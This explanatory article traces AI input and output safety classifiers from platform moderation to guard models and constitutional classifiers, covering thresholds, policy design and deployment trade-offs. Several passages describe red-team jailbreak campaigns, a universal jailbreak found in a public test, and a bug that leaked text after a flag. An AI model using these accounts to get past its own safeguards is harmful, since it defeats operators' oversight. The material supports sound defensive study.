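# Input and output classifiers in AI deployment, judged by the record of platform content moderation

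## What these classifiers are and how they grew out of platform moderation

An input classifier is a program that scores a user's request to an AI model before the model answers it. An output classifier scores the model's answer before or while the user sees it. Companies that run chat assistants and similar services use these classifiers as a second layer of protection, because the first layer, training the model to decline certain requests, does not always work. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI, describes the classifiers as a way to catch what training failed to prevent, at the time somebody asks a question.

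The method came from social platforms. Platform moderation means the rules, software, reviewers and appeals a platform uses to handle what its users post. King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, recall that Facebook at first relied on people to report posts they thought inappropriate, and they call the growing role of technology the biggest change since then. Platforms have run automated filters on a very large and sometimes hostile public for years. AI companies have a much shorter record, so the platforms' experience is the obvious place to learn what happens to such filters after launch.

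### One post on a platform

When someone uploads a video to TikTok, one automated check compares the file with material that moderators have already removed. TikTok (2021) explained in April of that year that it keeps a unique identifier for such material, including images of child sexual exploitation, and uses it to find copies and stop repeat uploads. Another check is a classifier, which estimates whether new material breaks a rule. TikTok (2021) said in July that, in the United States and Canada, the software flags a possible violation and a member of the safety team reviews it. If the reviewer confirms the violation, TikTok removes the video, tells the creator why and offers an appeal; otherwise, the video goes up.

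Moderation continues after publication. Viewers can report the video. According to TikTok's *Content moderation*, the company may also send videos with many views back to its moderators, and human moderators review appeals.

Other platforms rely more on automation. On Facebook and Instagram, most removals happen automatically, and only some flagged posts go to a review team, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. Meta says that for most types of violation, its technology finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before any user reports it. TikTok said it removed more than 80% of violating videos before anyone viewed them. Both figures come from the companies themselves and cover only violations that people or software eventually found.

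A match shows that a file is a copy of something a person has already judged, so it deserves more trust than a classifier's prediction about new material. *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (2023), a survey of research on moderating encrypted messages, says that a weaker response or more openness towards the user may therefore be appropriate when a service relies on machine learning.

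### One request to an AI service

*How to use the moderation API*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build on its models, includes working code that checks both requests and answers. The program sends the user's request to the input classifier and the main model at the same time, so the check adds little waiting time. If the classifier flags the request, the program cancels the model's work and returns a stock reply. Otherwise, it waits for the finished answer, runs that through the classifier too, and shows it only if it isn't flagged. Because the classifier and the model run at the same time, the developer sometimes pays for an answer that nobody will read.

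The guide tries this on three requests. A user who "would kill for" a cup of coffee gets an ordinary answer with general suggestions about where to find one. A user who wants to hurt some people and asks how to do it gets the stock reply. A third user asks for a detailed scene from a violent film. That request passes the input check, but the output check stops the answer.

No human reviews the flag or hears an appeal in this sequence. The blocked user sees a message that the input was "flagged as inappropriate" and an invitation to rephrase it. Some companies build more than this around their filters, but the basic system makes two automated guesses and immediately follows each with the strongest available response, which is nearly the opposite of what the encryption survey recommends for guesses.

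AI agents, which act through other software, add another place to check. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* proposes using a fast, cheap language model to screen requests, answers and "tool inputs", the material an agent receives from the software it uses. Its sample instructions use the word "unsafe" broadly, covering attempts to make the agent ignore its instructions but also homework, sports and criticism of the operator's brands.

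### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these classifiers return a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 for each type of forbidden content. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. A harmless text above the threshold is a false positive. A harmful text below it is a false negative, or a miss. Here is an invented example with 1,000 texts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
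|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Harmless | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all texts that are harmful, here 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 48 of 960, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 36 of 84, or about 43%. More than half of the texts this classifier flags are therefore harmless, despite its high recall and low false positive rate.

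Accuracy, the share of all texts that the classifier sorts correctly, doesn't show this. The classifier in the table has an accuracy of 94.8%, which is lower than the 96% that a program would get by never flagging anything.

Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the classifier. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Real base rates can be far below 4%. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on the classifier behind its moderation service, reports self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user requests and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At a base rate of 0.04%, with the table's recall and 5% false positive rate, precision drops to about 0.7%, so about 139 of every 140 flags would fall on harmless texts. To make even half the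 flags correct, the operator would have to bring the false positive rate down to about 1 in 2,800.

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless users, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better classifier, or more information about the text, reduces both kinds of error at once.

### From comment sections to guard models

The history of these classifiers starts with newspaper comments. In 2017 Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company, released Perspective API, a service that other websites could call from their own software. A site sent in a comment and got back a score for "toxicity". Nieman Lab reported at the launch that Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "likely to make you leave a discussion". Jigsaw had trained the system on hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by people.

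Perspective scored comments, and client sites decided how to use the scores. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that some sites warned commenters before they posted, some sorted the queue for human moderators, and some published low-scoring comments without review. Staff at the New York Times had moderated so carefully that only about 10% of its articles could take comments. The software made the moderators faster, and the newspaper tripled the number of articles open to comments, according to *New York Times: Using AI to host better conversations* (Adams, 2018). Adams was a product manager at Jigsaw, but the claim is modest and easy to believe.

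Perspective API was also free, and it answered within about 100 milliseconds. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. The service closes at the end of 2026. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) kept the standard version of their new model to about 102 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) so that it could respond quickly.

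Language-model researchers then adopted Perspective, a tool for sorting reader comments, and it became a standard for judging AI systems. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) applied Perspective's scores to machine-written text and counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Other researchers used the scores to filter toxic text out of training data. Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers that do this and 61 that use Perspective to evaluate language models.

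The move exposed a disagreement about what the score meant. *RealToxicityPrompts* treated it as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, which no real stream of text resembles. Suppose the two pools differ only in their mix of harmful and harmless texts. If a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one in an evenly split pool, then in traffic like that of the table, with 40 harmful texts for every 960 harmless ones, the same evidence gives odds of 360 to 960, a probability of about 27%. A score of 0.5 would mean 4%, the base rate. An operator who uses someone else's threshold is therefore also assuming their base rate.

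OpenAI's moderation endpoint, described in a paper by Markov and colleagues, came next. Like Perspective, it took in text and returned a score for each category, and its developers used half of Jigsaw's public training data. But it was meant for the inputs and outputs of language models, and OpenAI built it from a small GPT model and trained it partly on the company's own traffic. Its eight categories included self-harm and sexual content, which Perspective did not explicitly detect.

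The older moderation material carried over only partly to language models. Markov and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which sums up precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. A version trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.417 for hate and 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic. After the team added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled samples of that traffic, the scores rose to 0.843 and 0.621. Requests to a language model tend to be much longer than tweets, and many contain worked examples for the model to imitate. Definitions of harm also differed between developers, and in a direct comparison each classifier did better on data labelled to its maker's definitions. Perspective scored higher on four of the five labels in Jigsaw's test set, and OpenAI's classifier scored higher on the set that OpenAI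 had labelled.

In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, which made the classifier itself a language model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, call the existing moderation tools "a reasonable starting point" and then give four complaints about them. The tools did not distinguish the risk in a user's message from the risk in the AI's reply. Each enforced one fixed policy. Developers could reach them only through an API and so could not retrain them. And they ran on small models. The complaint about fixed policies seems the weightiest, since it applies to any operator whose rules differ from the vendor's. (To list OpenAI's endpoint among tools "built to moderate online content" is a little unfair, given what OpenAI built it for.)

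Llama Guard is a guard model, a language model trained or instructed to decide whether text breaks a written policy. It receives that policy as part of its input. The operator supplies a numbered list of forbidden categories in plain words, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the AI's. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories that apply. It still produces a score, as older classifiers did, which is the probability it gives to that first word. Taking the policy as input makes the classifier more flexible but requires more computing power, since Llama Guard has 7 billion parameters, nearly seventy times as many as the standard Perspective model of 2022. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, it also shifts responsibility for defining harm to whoever writes the prompt.

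From 2025, developers added classifiers for narrow and severe dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. An early example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. These systems still check both the model's inputs and its outputs against a policy written in plain language, but they needed their own data. Of the 13,997 examples in Llama Guard's dataset, only 166 had a user request in the category for guns and illegal weapons, compared with 3,915 for criminal planning.

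Platform moderation now borrows from AI deployment too. Google Cloud offers the same Gemini models for filtering in AI services and for content moderation on platforms. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* claims that, in the company's own early tests, newer AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

### What changes at generation time

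Generation time is the interval between a user's request and the delivery of the model's answer. A classifier that runs in this interval may be technically identical to a platform's classifier but perform a different task.

Unlike a platform, an AI company runs the system that writes the text. A platform can carry or refuse a post, but an AI company can also stop an answer halfway, replace it, or retrain the model to stop producing such answers. The company is also less able to argue that the words are someone else's. Rieder and Skop trace present-day moderation to laws such as section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for their users' speech, and a chatbot's answer is not the user's speech in any plain sense. Because the text is new, there is also little for a matching system to match, so the most reliable tool platforms have is mostly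 of little use.

The exchange is private as well. Nobody else sees the answer or can report it, and there is no view count to draw a moderator's attention. Meta's 90% figure implies that in most categories up to a tenth of what the company acts on may come to light through user reports. An AI service lacks this backup, so the operator does not learn of a miss unless it searches its own records. Platforms also use what they catch late to improve their software. TikTok, for example, says that its moderators' feedback helps its systems pick up new trends. A filter on private conversations gets much less of this correction automatically.

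Chatbots also leave less time for review. TikTok can hold a flagged video until somebody has watched it, and the uploader may hardly notice. A person in a chat window is waiting, so the classifier has to decide in fractions of a second, with no time for anyone to review the answer before it is delivered. Perspective had a similar time limit, but a newspaper could use its scores to queue comments for people to review later.

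One change from platform moderation favours the AI company, which can see the full request. Perspective scored the first 501 characters of each text in isolation, without knowing who was speaking or to whom. Hartmann and colleagues connect this to some familiar errors, such as labelling replies to hate speech as hateful. An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request that led to it, so it has the context that Perspective lacked. Inan and colleagues illustrate why both matter with an example in which a user asks an innocent question about how to buy a tiger in America and an AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. Still, the conversation shows only what the user chose to type, so a classifier may be unable to tell a chemistry student from a poisoner who sends the same sentence.

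### Harm to an audience and help to one person

Perspective defines toxicity by a comment's effect on the other people in a discussion, so a comment with no readers would do no harm of this kind. Because the harm grows with the audience, late removal still does a good deal of good. A platform that takes down a video after 100 views, when it would have reached 10,000, has prevented 99% of the exposure.

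Instructions for making a weapon can do damage if they reach even one person who would use them, and deleting the text after that person has received it does not take the information back. A clear, polite explanation of how to make a nerve agent also contains nothing that a toxicity score was designed to measure.

The categories gradually came to reflect the second purpose. In 2022 OpenAI's classifier was built to detect text that depicted or supported violence and self-harm, and none of its eight categories mentioned instructions. The current list of thirteen includes "self-harm/instructions" and "illicit/violent". Llama Guard's weapons category covers statements that "could help people plan or execute" crimes, wording that concerns what the text enables people to do. Its violence and hate category puts slurs and help with planning an attack under one label.

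Combining them is convenient for the engineer, since one model can look for everything in one pass, but it makes the threshold harder to choose. If the classifier misses a slur in a private chat, one person reads an unpleasant sentence, which they quite possibly asked for. If it misses usable instructions for a biological weapon, a single reader could harm many people. A recall of 90% might be adequate for slurs, but for weapon instructions it means that one such request in ten gets through, and a determined user can ask more than once.

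## Writing the policy and training the classifier

A classifier enforces a rule, so the first job is to decide on the rule. Developers have used four kinds of rule. The oldest is a general toxicity score. Newer classifiers use a fixed list of hazard categories, a policy that the model reads each time it judges a text, or a constitution, which is a written list of allowed and disallowed content, usually for one narrow danger. These differ in what they can express, but the difference will probably matter most to an operator when the rule has to change.

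### What a change of rule costs

A site that uses Perspective API has to accept Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The site can change its threshold to tolerate more or less rudeness, but no threshold will let it allow swearing and forbid false medical advice, because the score measures only rudeness. Changing the definition would require new human labels and a newly trained model, which only Jigsaw could supply.

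A fixed list of hazards can express more. Llama Guard comes with one, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, has another in its safety benchmark AILuminate. A shared list gives companies a common vocabulary, but a category's name only partly settles what belongs in it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models apply written policies, adapts ten domains from AILuminate. These domains, which include fraud, privacy and academic integrity, were chosen because their boundaries commonly vary between organisations.

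An operator can drop a category from such a list by ignoring its score, but adding or redefining one takes much more work. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains why. The developers of a traditional classifier pick out thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand, and the classifier infers the rule from what the unsafe ones have in common. It is never given the policy itself, so if the company rewrites the policy without changing the examples, the classifier keeps enforcing the old version.

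Llama Guard is a partial exception because an operator can edit the list in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues still count it as a fixed-list guard, since its training ties it to a predefined set of risks. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) also found that guards built for general safety categories did poorly at checking compliance with a policy they were given.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight guard models, which anyone can download and run, for operators who want to write their own rules. The operator supplies a policy and a text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies to the text before giving a verdict. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use it to find fake reviews. The operator changes the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner,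 to launch new products under strict policies and relax those policies as it learns more about the risks.

Using a model that reads the policy directly shifts the work from training the classifier to running it. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. It also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. *CourtGuard* (2026) objects that a tool like gpt-oss-safeguard ties the operator to one underlying model. This seems a smaller problem, because another model could read the same policy text, though the operator would have to test the policy again with that model.

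A long policy also needs someone to maintain it. *RePolicy* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, includes a library of 30 policies containing 358 clauses and warns that the guard's decisions depend on whether those policies are correct, complete and current.

A constitution combines the last two approaches. The developer writes the rule in plain language, as for gpt-oss-safeguard, but then uses it to generate examples and trains a classifier on them. Changing the rule means editing the constitution, generating new examples and training again, without paying people to label anything. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that this let them adapt quickly when they noticed weaknesses during development.

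| Kind of rule | Example | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | Perspective API | New human labels and retraining by the vendor |
| Fixed list of hazards | Llama Guard, AILuminate | New examples and retraining for each category added or redefined |
| Policy read at run time | gpt-oss-safeguard | Editing the text, with more computing on every check |
| Constitution | Constitutional Classifiers | Editing the list, generating new examples and retraining |

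All four also require a fresh round of testing, which is easy to forget when the edit itself takes a minute.

### How reliably models apply a written policy

The case for run-time policies depends on the model following them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to judge each text correctly under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the ordinary model it was made from. The special training helped, but gpt-oss-safeguard-120b still gave at least one wrong verdict on more than half the texts.

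*SafePyramid* shows that models have more trouble applying a policy when its rules have exceptions or use unfamiliar terms. Zhang and colleagues wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. The third had about 33 rules in invented terminology, so that a model couldn't rely on prior knowledge about safety. The model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, did so in 54.0% of cases with the first policy, 35.3% with the second and 12.9% with the third. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%.

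Some of these results are less bad than they look, because the longer list of rules alone could account for GPT-5.5's fall from 54% to 35%. If a model judges each rule correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 16 rules right in about 52% of cases (0.96¹⁶) and all 29 right in about 31%. At the same accuracy, it would get all 33 right in about 26%, so the longer list can't account for the third result. Unfamiliar concepts do seem to make the task harder, which matters to any company whose policy uses its own terms.

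The score of gpt-oss-safeguard collapsed for a different reason. When Zhang and colleagues gave it one rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy relevant to that rule, its score on the second policy rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The smaller model can apply a rule but does poorly with a long document. An operator can therefore gain a lot by splitting a policy up, but must then run the guard once for each rule.

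Models often matched a keyword and ignored who was speaking, so they treated statements the chatbot had quoted or denied as ones it had endorsed. Perspective had a similar problem earlier with replies to hate speech. Models also often applied exceptions too readily, because one phrase in the conversation resembled the condition for the exception. A policy should probably state whose words each rule covers and contain few exceptions.

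*AdaGuard* (2026), another guard that works from policies written by its users, reports higher scores, but on easier tests. Its 4-billion-parameter model reaches 89.30% accuracy on one benchmark and 71.82% on a second. These figures count yes-or-no verdicts, which a model can get right while citing the wrong rule. The second benchmark comes from *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), and Zhang and colleagues complain that many of its rules, such as "Never use emojis", have little to do with safety. *AdaGuard* sensibly puts the policy in a trusted part of the prompt and marks the conversation as untrusted, which should make it harder for a user's text to pass as part of the rule.

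OpenAI warns that such a guard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy the model was supposed to interpret. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image guards, offers a better check than reading that reasoning. It keeps the image the same, changes only the policy so that the correct answer flips, and gives credit only if the guard gets both versions right. A guard that ignored the policy and judged only whether the image was generally dangerous would fail every pair. Skill with some policies can also carry over poorly to others, as one specialised guard scored 62.5 on policy families used in training and 39.5 on definitions held back from it.

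### Anthropic's four cyber categories

In July 2026 Anthropic published the rule behind the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5. The rule sorts requests into four categories by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders.

Prohibited use covers activities that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems through their computers, and sending stolen data out of a victim's network. The classifiers should block all of these. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including those for avoiding detection, but prohibits them because they can do a lot of damage and often turn up in real attacks.

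High-risk dual use covers breaking into systems, gaining higher privileges once inside, and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Criminals do these things, and so do security professionals hired to test a company's defences.

Low-risk dual use leans towards defence. It includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin against missing more dangerous ones.

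Benign use includes debugging, installing patches, studying logs, training staff and taking malware apart to understand it. If the classifiers block any of this, Anthropic treats the block as a false positive.

The second category is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital hires a consultant to test its network, and the consultant asks Claude how to get from an ordinary user account to an administrator's. A thief with a stolen password could ask the same question in the same words. According to Anthropic, the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. But the classifier sees only the conversation, not the contract that gives the consultant permission, and the thief could claim to have a contract too.

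A classifier that reasons more carefully would not solve this, because the hospital request fits both an innocent and a harmful reading in every word. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trains a guard to write out the most plausible reading of each kind and then decide between them. This is a reasonable way to stop a model from settling too early on one interpretation, but it does not help when the wording fits both. For now, Anthropic blocks the whole category until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Most of the immediate harm is to honest security testers, who lose help with their ordinary work.

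The boundary between high and low risk also depends partly on what competing products can do at the time. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow it to find the rest. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A model that could have found it then would have helped attackers a great deal, but every scanner detects it today, so the same help adds nothing. As other models improve, requests will move from high to low risk without anybody editing the policy, but a classifier trained on older examples will still apply the old boundary.

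Anthropic also lists what these classifiers do not cover, such as ordinary fraud, cheating in games and solving CAPTCHAs. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic considers others harmless. Without such a list, people labelling the training data have to guess whether a phishing message with no malware counts as a cyberattack.

### From real posts to synthetic examples

Platforms train their classifiers mainly on real posts, which reviewers label according to whether they break a rule. These posts contain the slang, spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences that the classifier will later encounter.

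Examples of serious harm are hard to collect because they are rare. At the 0.04% rate that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm, reviewers would have to read about 2.5 million randomly chosen requests to find 1,000 examples. A targeted search would take less reading, but requests about chemical weapons must be rarer still, and a reviewer may need a chemistry degree to recognise one.

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, avoided the search by generating the examples. Their procedure for a chemical-weapons classifier ran roughly as follows:

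1. The team wrote two lists. The harmful list covers acquiring, producing and using the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, and getting around the controls on them. The harmless list includes school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products. It also includes crimes outside chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier isn't responsible for them.
2. A language model trained to help without refusing wrote user requests for the items on both lists. It then wrote harmful and harmless answers to each request.
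3. A second model removed any refusals that had slipped in, since a refusal with the label "harmful" would teach the classifier the wrong lesson.
4. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known evasion attempts. The meaning stayed the same, so the label did too.
5. The team added a pool of harmless material. It came from outside contractors and not from Claude's users.
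6. The team trained one model to judge requests and another to judge answers.
7. When a version blocked harmless topics too often, the team could add those topics to the harmless list and train again.

Training the output classifier takes some care, because it must decide before the answer is complete. Its label *y* says whether the full answer of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words) is harmful. Training asks for a prediction after every token and minimises

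loss = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*(*y* = 1 | first *T′* tokens)), summed over *T′* = 1 to *T*

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. A classifier that recognises a dangerous answer only at its last word is penalised at every earlier word, so it learns to detect such answers early. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. Over training, the team gradually replaces each prediction with the highest one so far in the answer. This matches deployment, where the classifier can't reverse a decision to stop.

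Adding examples generated from the harmless list improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the classifier was already learning from the contractors' harmless material. This is probably because the added examples mark more precisely where the forbidden area ends, so the team can set a threshold that catches more attacks without blocking more harmless requests. Removing any one part of the list, including the crimes outside chemistry, made the classifier worse.

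Classifiers also did best when the team built them from a model that had not yet had any safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches a model to treat, for example, every discussion of explosives as dangerous, which conflicts with the narrower rule in the constitution. The same conflict may partly explain why guards do poorly on unfamiliar policies.

Synthetic examples cover only what the people who wrote the list thought of and what the model could generate. Real users and attackers may do things that neither anticipated, so this method needs testing on real people more than most methods do.

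### The 2025 study

Sharma and colleagues ran such a test on a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, and about 183 were active. The team estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours". The estimate relies partly on hours the testers reported themselves, so it may be too high.

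Each tester received ten forbidden questions and tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer them. The prize was up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on practically every question in a domain. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Testers sent in 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the best tester got six across all their reports.

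(One report did at first appear to answer everything. The classifier had worked, but a programming error let the user receive up to 128 more tokens after it had flagged the answer. The whole system needs testing, not just the model inside it.)

The team had set the prototype to favour security, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a rate too high for a public service. The refusal rate also makes the result less impressive, since blocking more can always make a filter harder to beat.

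Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model in which making a weapon takes many steps and the attacker must succeed at all of them. With full help from an unguarded AI, the attacker succeeds at each step 95% of the time. With the classifiers in place, the attacker gets full help for 60% of steps and only partial help for the rest, where the chance of success falls to 50%. The average is then 77% a step. Over 50 steps, the attacker succeeds about 8% of the time without the classifiers and about twice in a million with them. The model assumes that every step is independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake, and the team calls it illustrative. A patient attacker who can go back and ask again would do far better, so the comparison mainly explains why the team cared more about universal methods than occasional leaks.

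The team then improved the method, mainly by expanding the harmless list, using more data and resetting the thresholds. It also used a smaller model for the classifiers and trained them on the chemical-weapons constitution, which was narrower than the prototype's. The classifiers cut the share of about 10,000 synthetic attacks that got through from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase too small to be statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

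The prototype resisted 3,000 hours of attack by human testers, but it had a 44% refusal rate. The updated version blocked only 0.38% more traffic, but human testers never attacked it, and the team evaluated it on attacks generated by software. People often attribute both results to the same system. Some of the generated attacks used methods absent from the training data, which makes the test fairer, but the same group wrote both the training set and the test.

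Refusals also fell partly because the rule was narrower. When the team applied its improved method to the original constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. This version resisted a sample of the testers' old attacks better than the prototype had, but the team says the results may not be fully representative because nobody had designed those attacks to beat this version.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets blocked. The updated classifiers had a false positive rate of 1.5% on basic chemistry questions from a standard exam set and 26.05% on a set of very difficult chemistry questions. They blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry conversations, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. Most people would never notice the filter, but a research chemist might run into it every day. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, so the errors may come partly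 from a small model's weak grasp of chemistry.

Anthropic tested a later system in a public demonstration in February 2025, in which people tried to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own summary of the research, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

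Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier for attackers than real life. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in service it could have updated them. Both points are fair, but the demonstration is still better evidence about determined attackers than the synthetic tests are, and it ended with a full break in under a week. Sharma and colleagues had predicted that continued testing would probably turn up weaknesses. Their group has continued to develop the method, most recently in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026).

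### When labellers disagree

All of these error rates compare a classifier's verdict with a label, and the labels are sometimes unreliable. Platforms have long known this. TikTok, for example, lets users appeal to human moderators, which would serve little purpose if moderators always reached the same decision. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation classifier each did better on its own maker's labels, so some of the apparent error was a disagreement between two groups of people about what counts as hateful.

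Even slight disagreement over labels can make them much less reliable when harm is rare. Take the earlier example of 1,000 texts, 40 of them harmful, and suppose a labeller gets 5% of each kind wrong. The labeller marks 38 of the harmful texts as harmful, but also 48 of the 960 harmless ones, so more than half of the 86 "harmful" labels are mistakes. A perfect classifier that flagged exactly the 40 harmful texts would match only 38 of those 86 labels, and its measured recall would be 44%.

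If the mistakes are slips, a fairly easy remedy is to have a second person check only the 86 texts that the first one marked. With the same error rate, and mistakes independent of the first person's, this would leave about 36 texts marked correctly and two or three marked wrongly. Real disagreement is harder to resolve, because when the policy leaves a case open, the result of a majority vote depends mostly on which labellers took part.

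Benchmarks tend to leave out unclear cases. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang and colleagues had three AI models vote on each label and asked human experts to review a random sample. The experts agreed with the models over 90% of the time, and the team removed the cases where they disagreed or found the rule ambiguous. This is good practice for a benchmark, but the reviewed part then contains only cases with a clear answer, while an operator also has to decide the unclear ones.

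Generated data hides disagreement even better, because each synthetic example takes its label from the procedure that produced it, so no two labellers ever differ. People would still read the constitution differently. Anthropic's harmless list, for instance, includes "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". Two chemists could easily disagree about whether a given paragraph is still basic, but the classifier is trained on whichever answer the generating model gave.

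An operator can find out how serious this is before training a classifier by having several people who know the subject separately apply the written policy to the same few hundred texts, including many difficult ones. If they disagree because the wording is vague, the operator should rewrite the policy. If they disagree because the text leaves out something they need to know, as with the hospital consultant, neither better wording nor a better classifier that reads the same text will help.

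## Placing the classifier: input, output, delay and computing cost

The operator decides whether a classifier reads the user's request, the model's answer or both. A classifier that reads the answer can do so while the model is writing it or after the model has finished. These choices affect what the classifier can catch, how long the user waits and how much of an answer the user has read if it stops partway.

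### What each position can see

An input classifier checks only the request, so if it flags one, the user gets no answer. Chen (2026) points out in *COGNIT-Guard* that such a filter works in front of any model, including one the operator rents from another company.

The weakness of an input classifier is that it has to predict the model's response. Suppose a user writes that they have been thinking about suicide. A good model might reply with sympathy and a helpline number, but a filter that blocks every mention of self-harm would replace that reply with a stock message. An input classifier can also pass a request whose answer breaks a rule, as happened with the request for a violent film scene in OpenAI's guide.

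An output classifier evaluates what the model wrote, but without the question it can't distinguish whether "Yes, but use half as much" is advice about salt or about a poison. An exchange classifier can, because it evaluates the question and reply together.

### Streaming the answer or holding it back

Most chat services stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes eight seconds to write a 400-token answer, but with streaming the user sees the first words almost at once. If the operator holds the answer back until a classifier has read all of it, the user sees nothing for those eight seconds and then waits for the check. A check of 60 milliseconds would add less than 1% to the wait, so a faster classifier would hardly help.

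A streaming classifier scores the answer as the model generates it and stops it when the score crosses the threshold. The user waits no longer than usual, but the classifier can't take back what is already on the screen. If it stops a 400-token answer at token 300, the user has already read three quarters of it. Half of a long laboratory procedure may be of little use to anyone, but stopping the answer partway is too late to prevent the harm from an insult in the first sentence.

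OpenAI has adopted a compromise for some higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), classifiers that need very little computing power monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a pattern that often precedes harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check reviews the conversation. The text resumes if that check finds nothing wrong, so only users whose answers are flagged have to wait.

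Holding back output until it has been checked causes less delay when nobody is reading it as it is generated. A program that needs the complete answer before it can use it waits only for the check. When an AI agent issues a command to delete a file, the command takes effect all at once, so a check that finishes afterwards is too late to prevent the deletion.

| Position | What the classifier reads | What the user waits for | What the user has seen when it fires |
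|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | The request | The check, unless it runs alongside the model | Nothing |
| Output only, held back | The finished answer | The whole answer, then the check | Nothing |
| Output only, streamed | The answer so far | Almost nothing extra | Everything up to that point |
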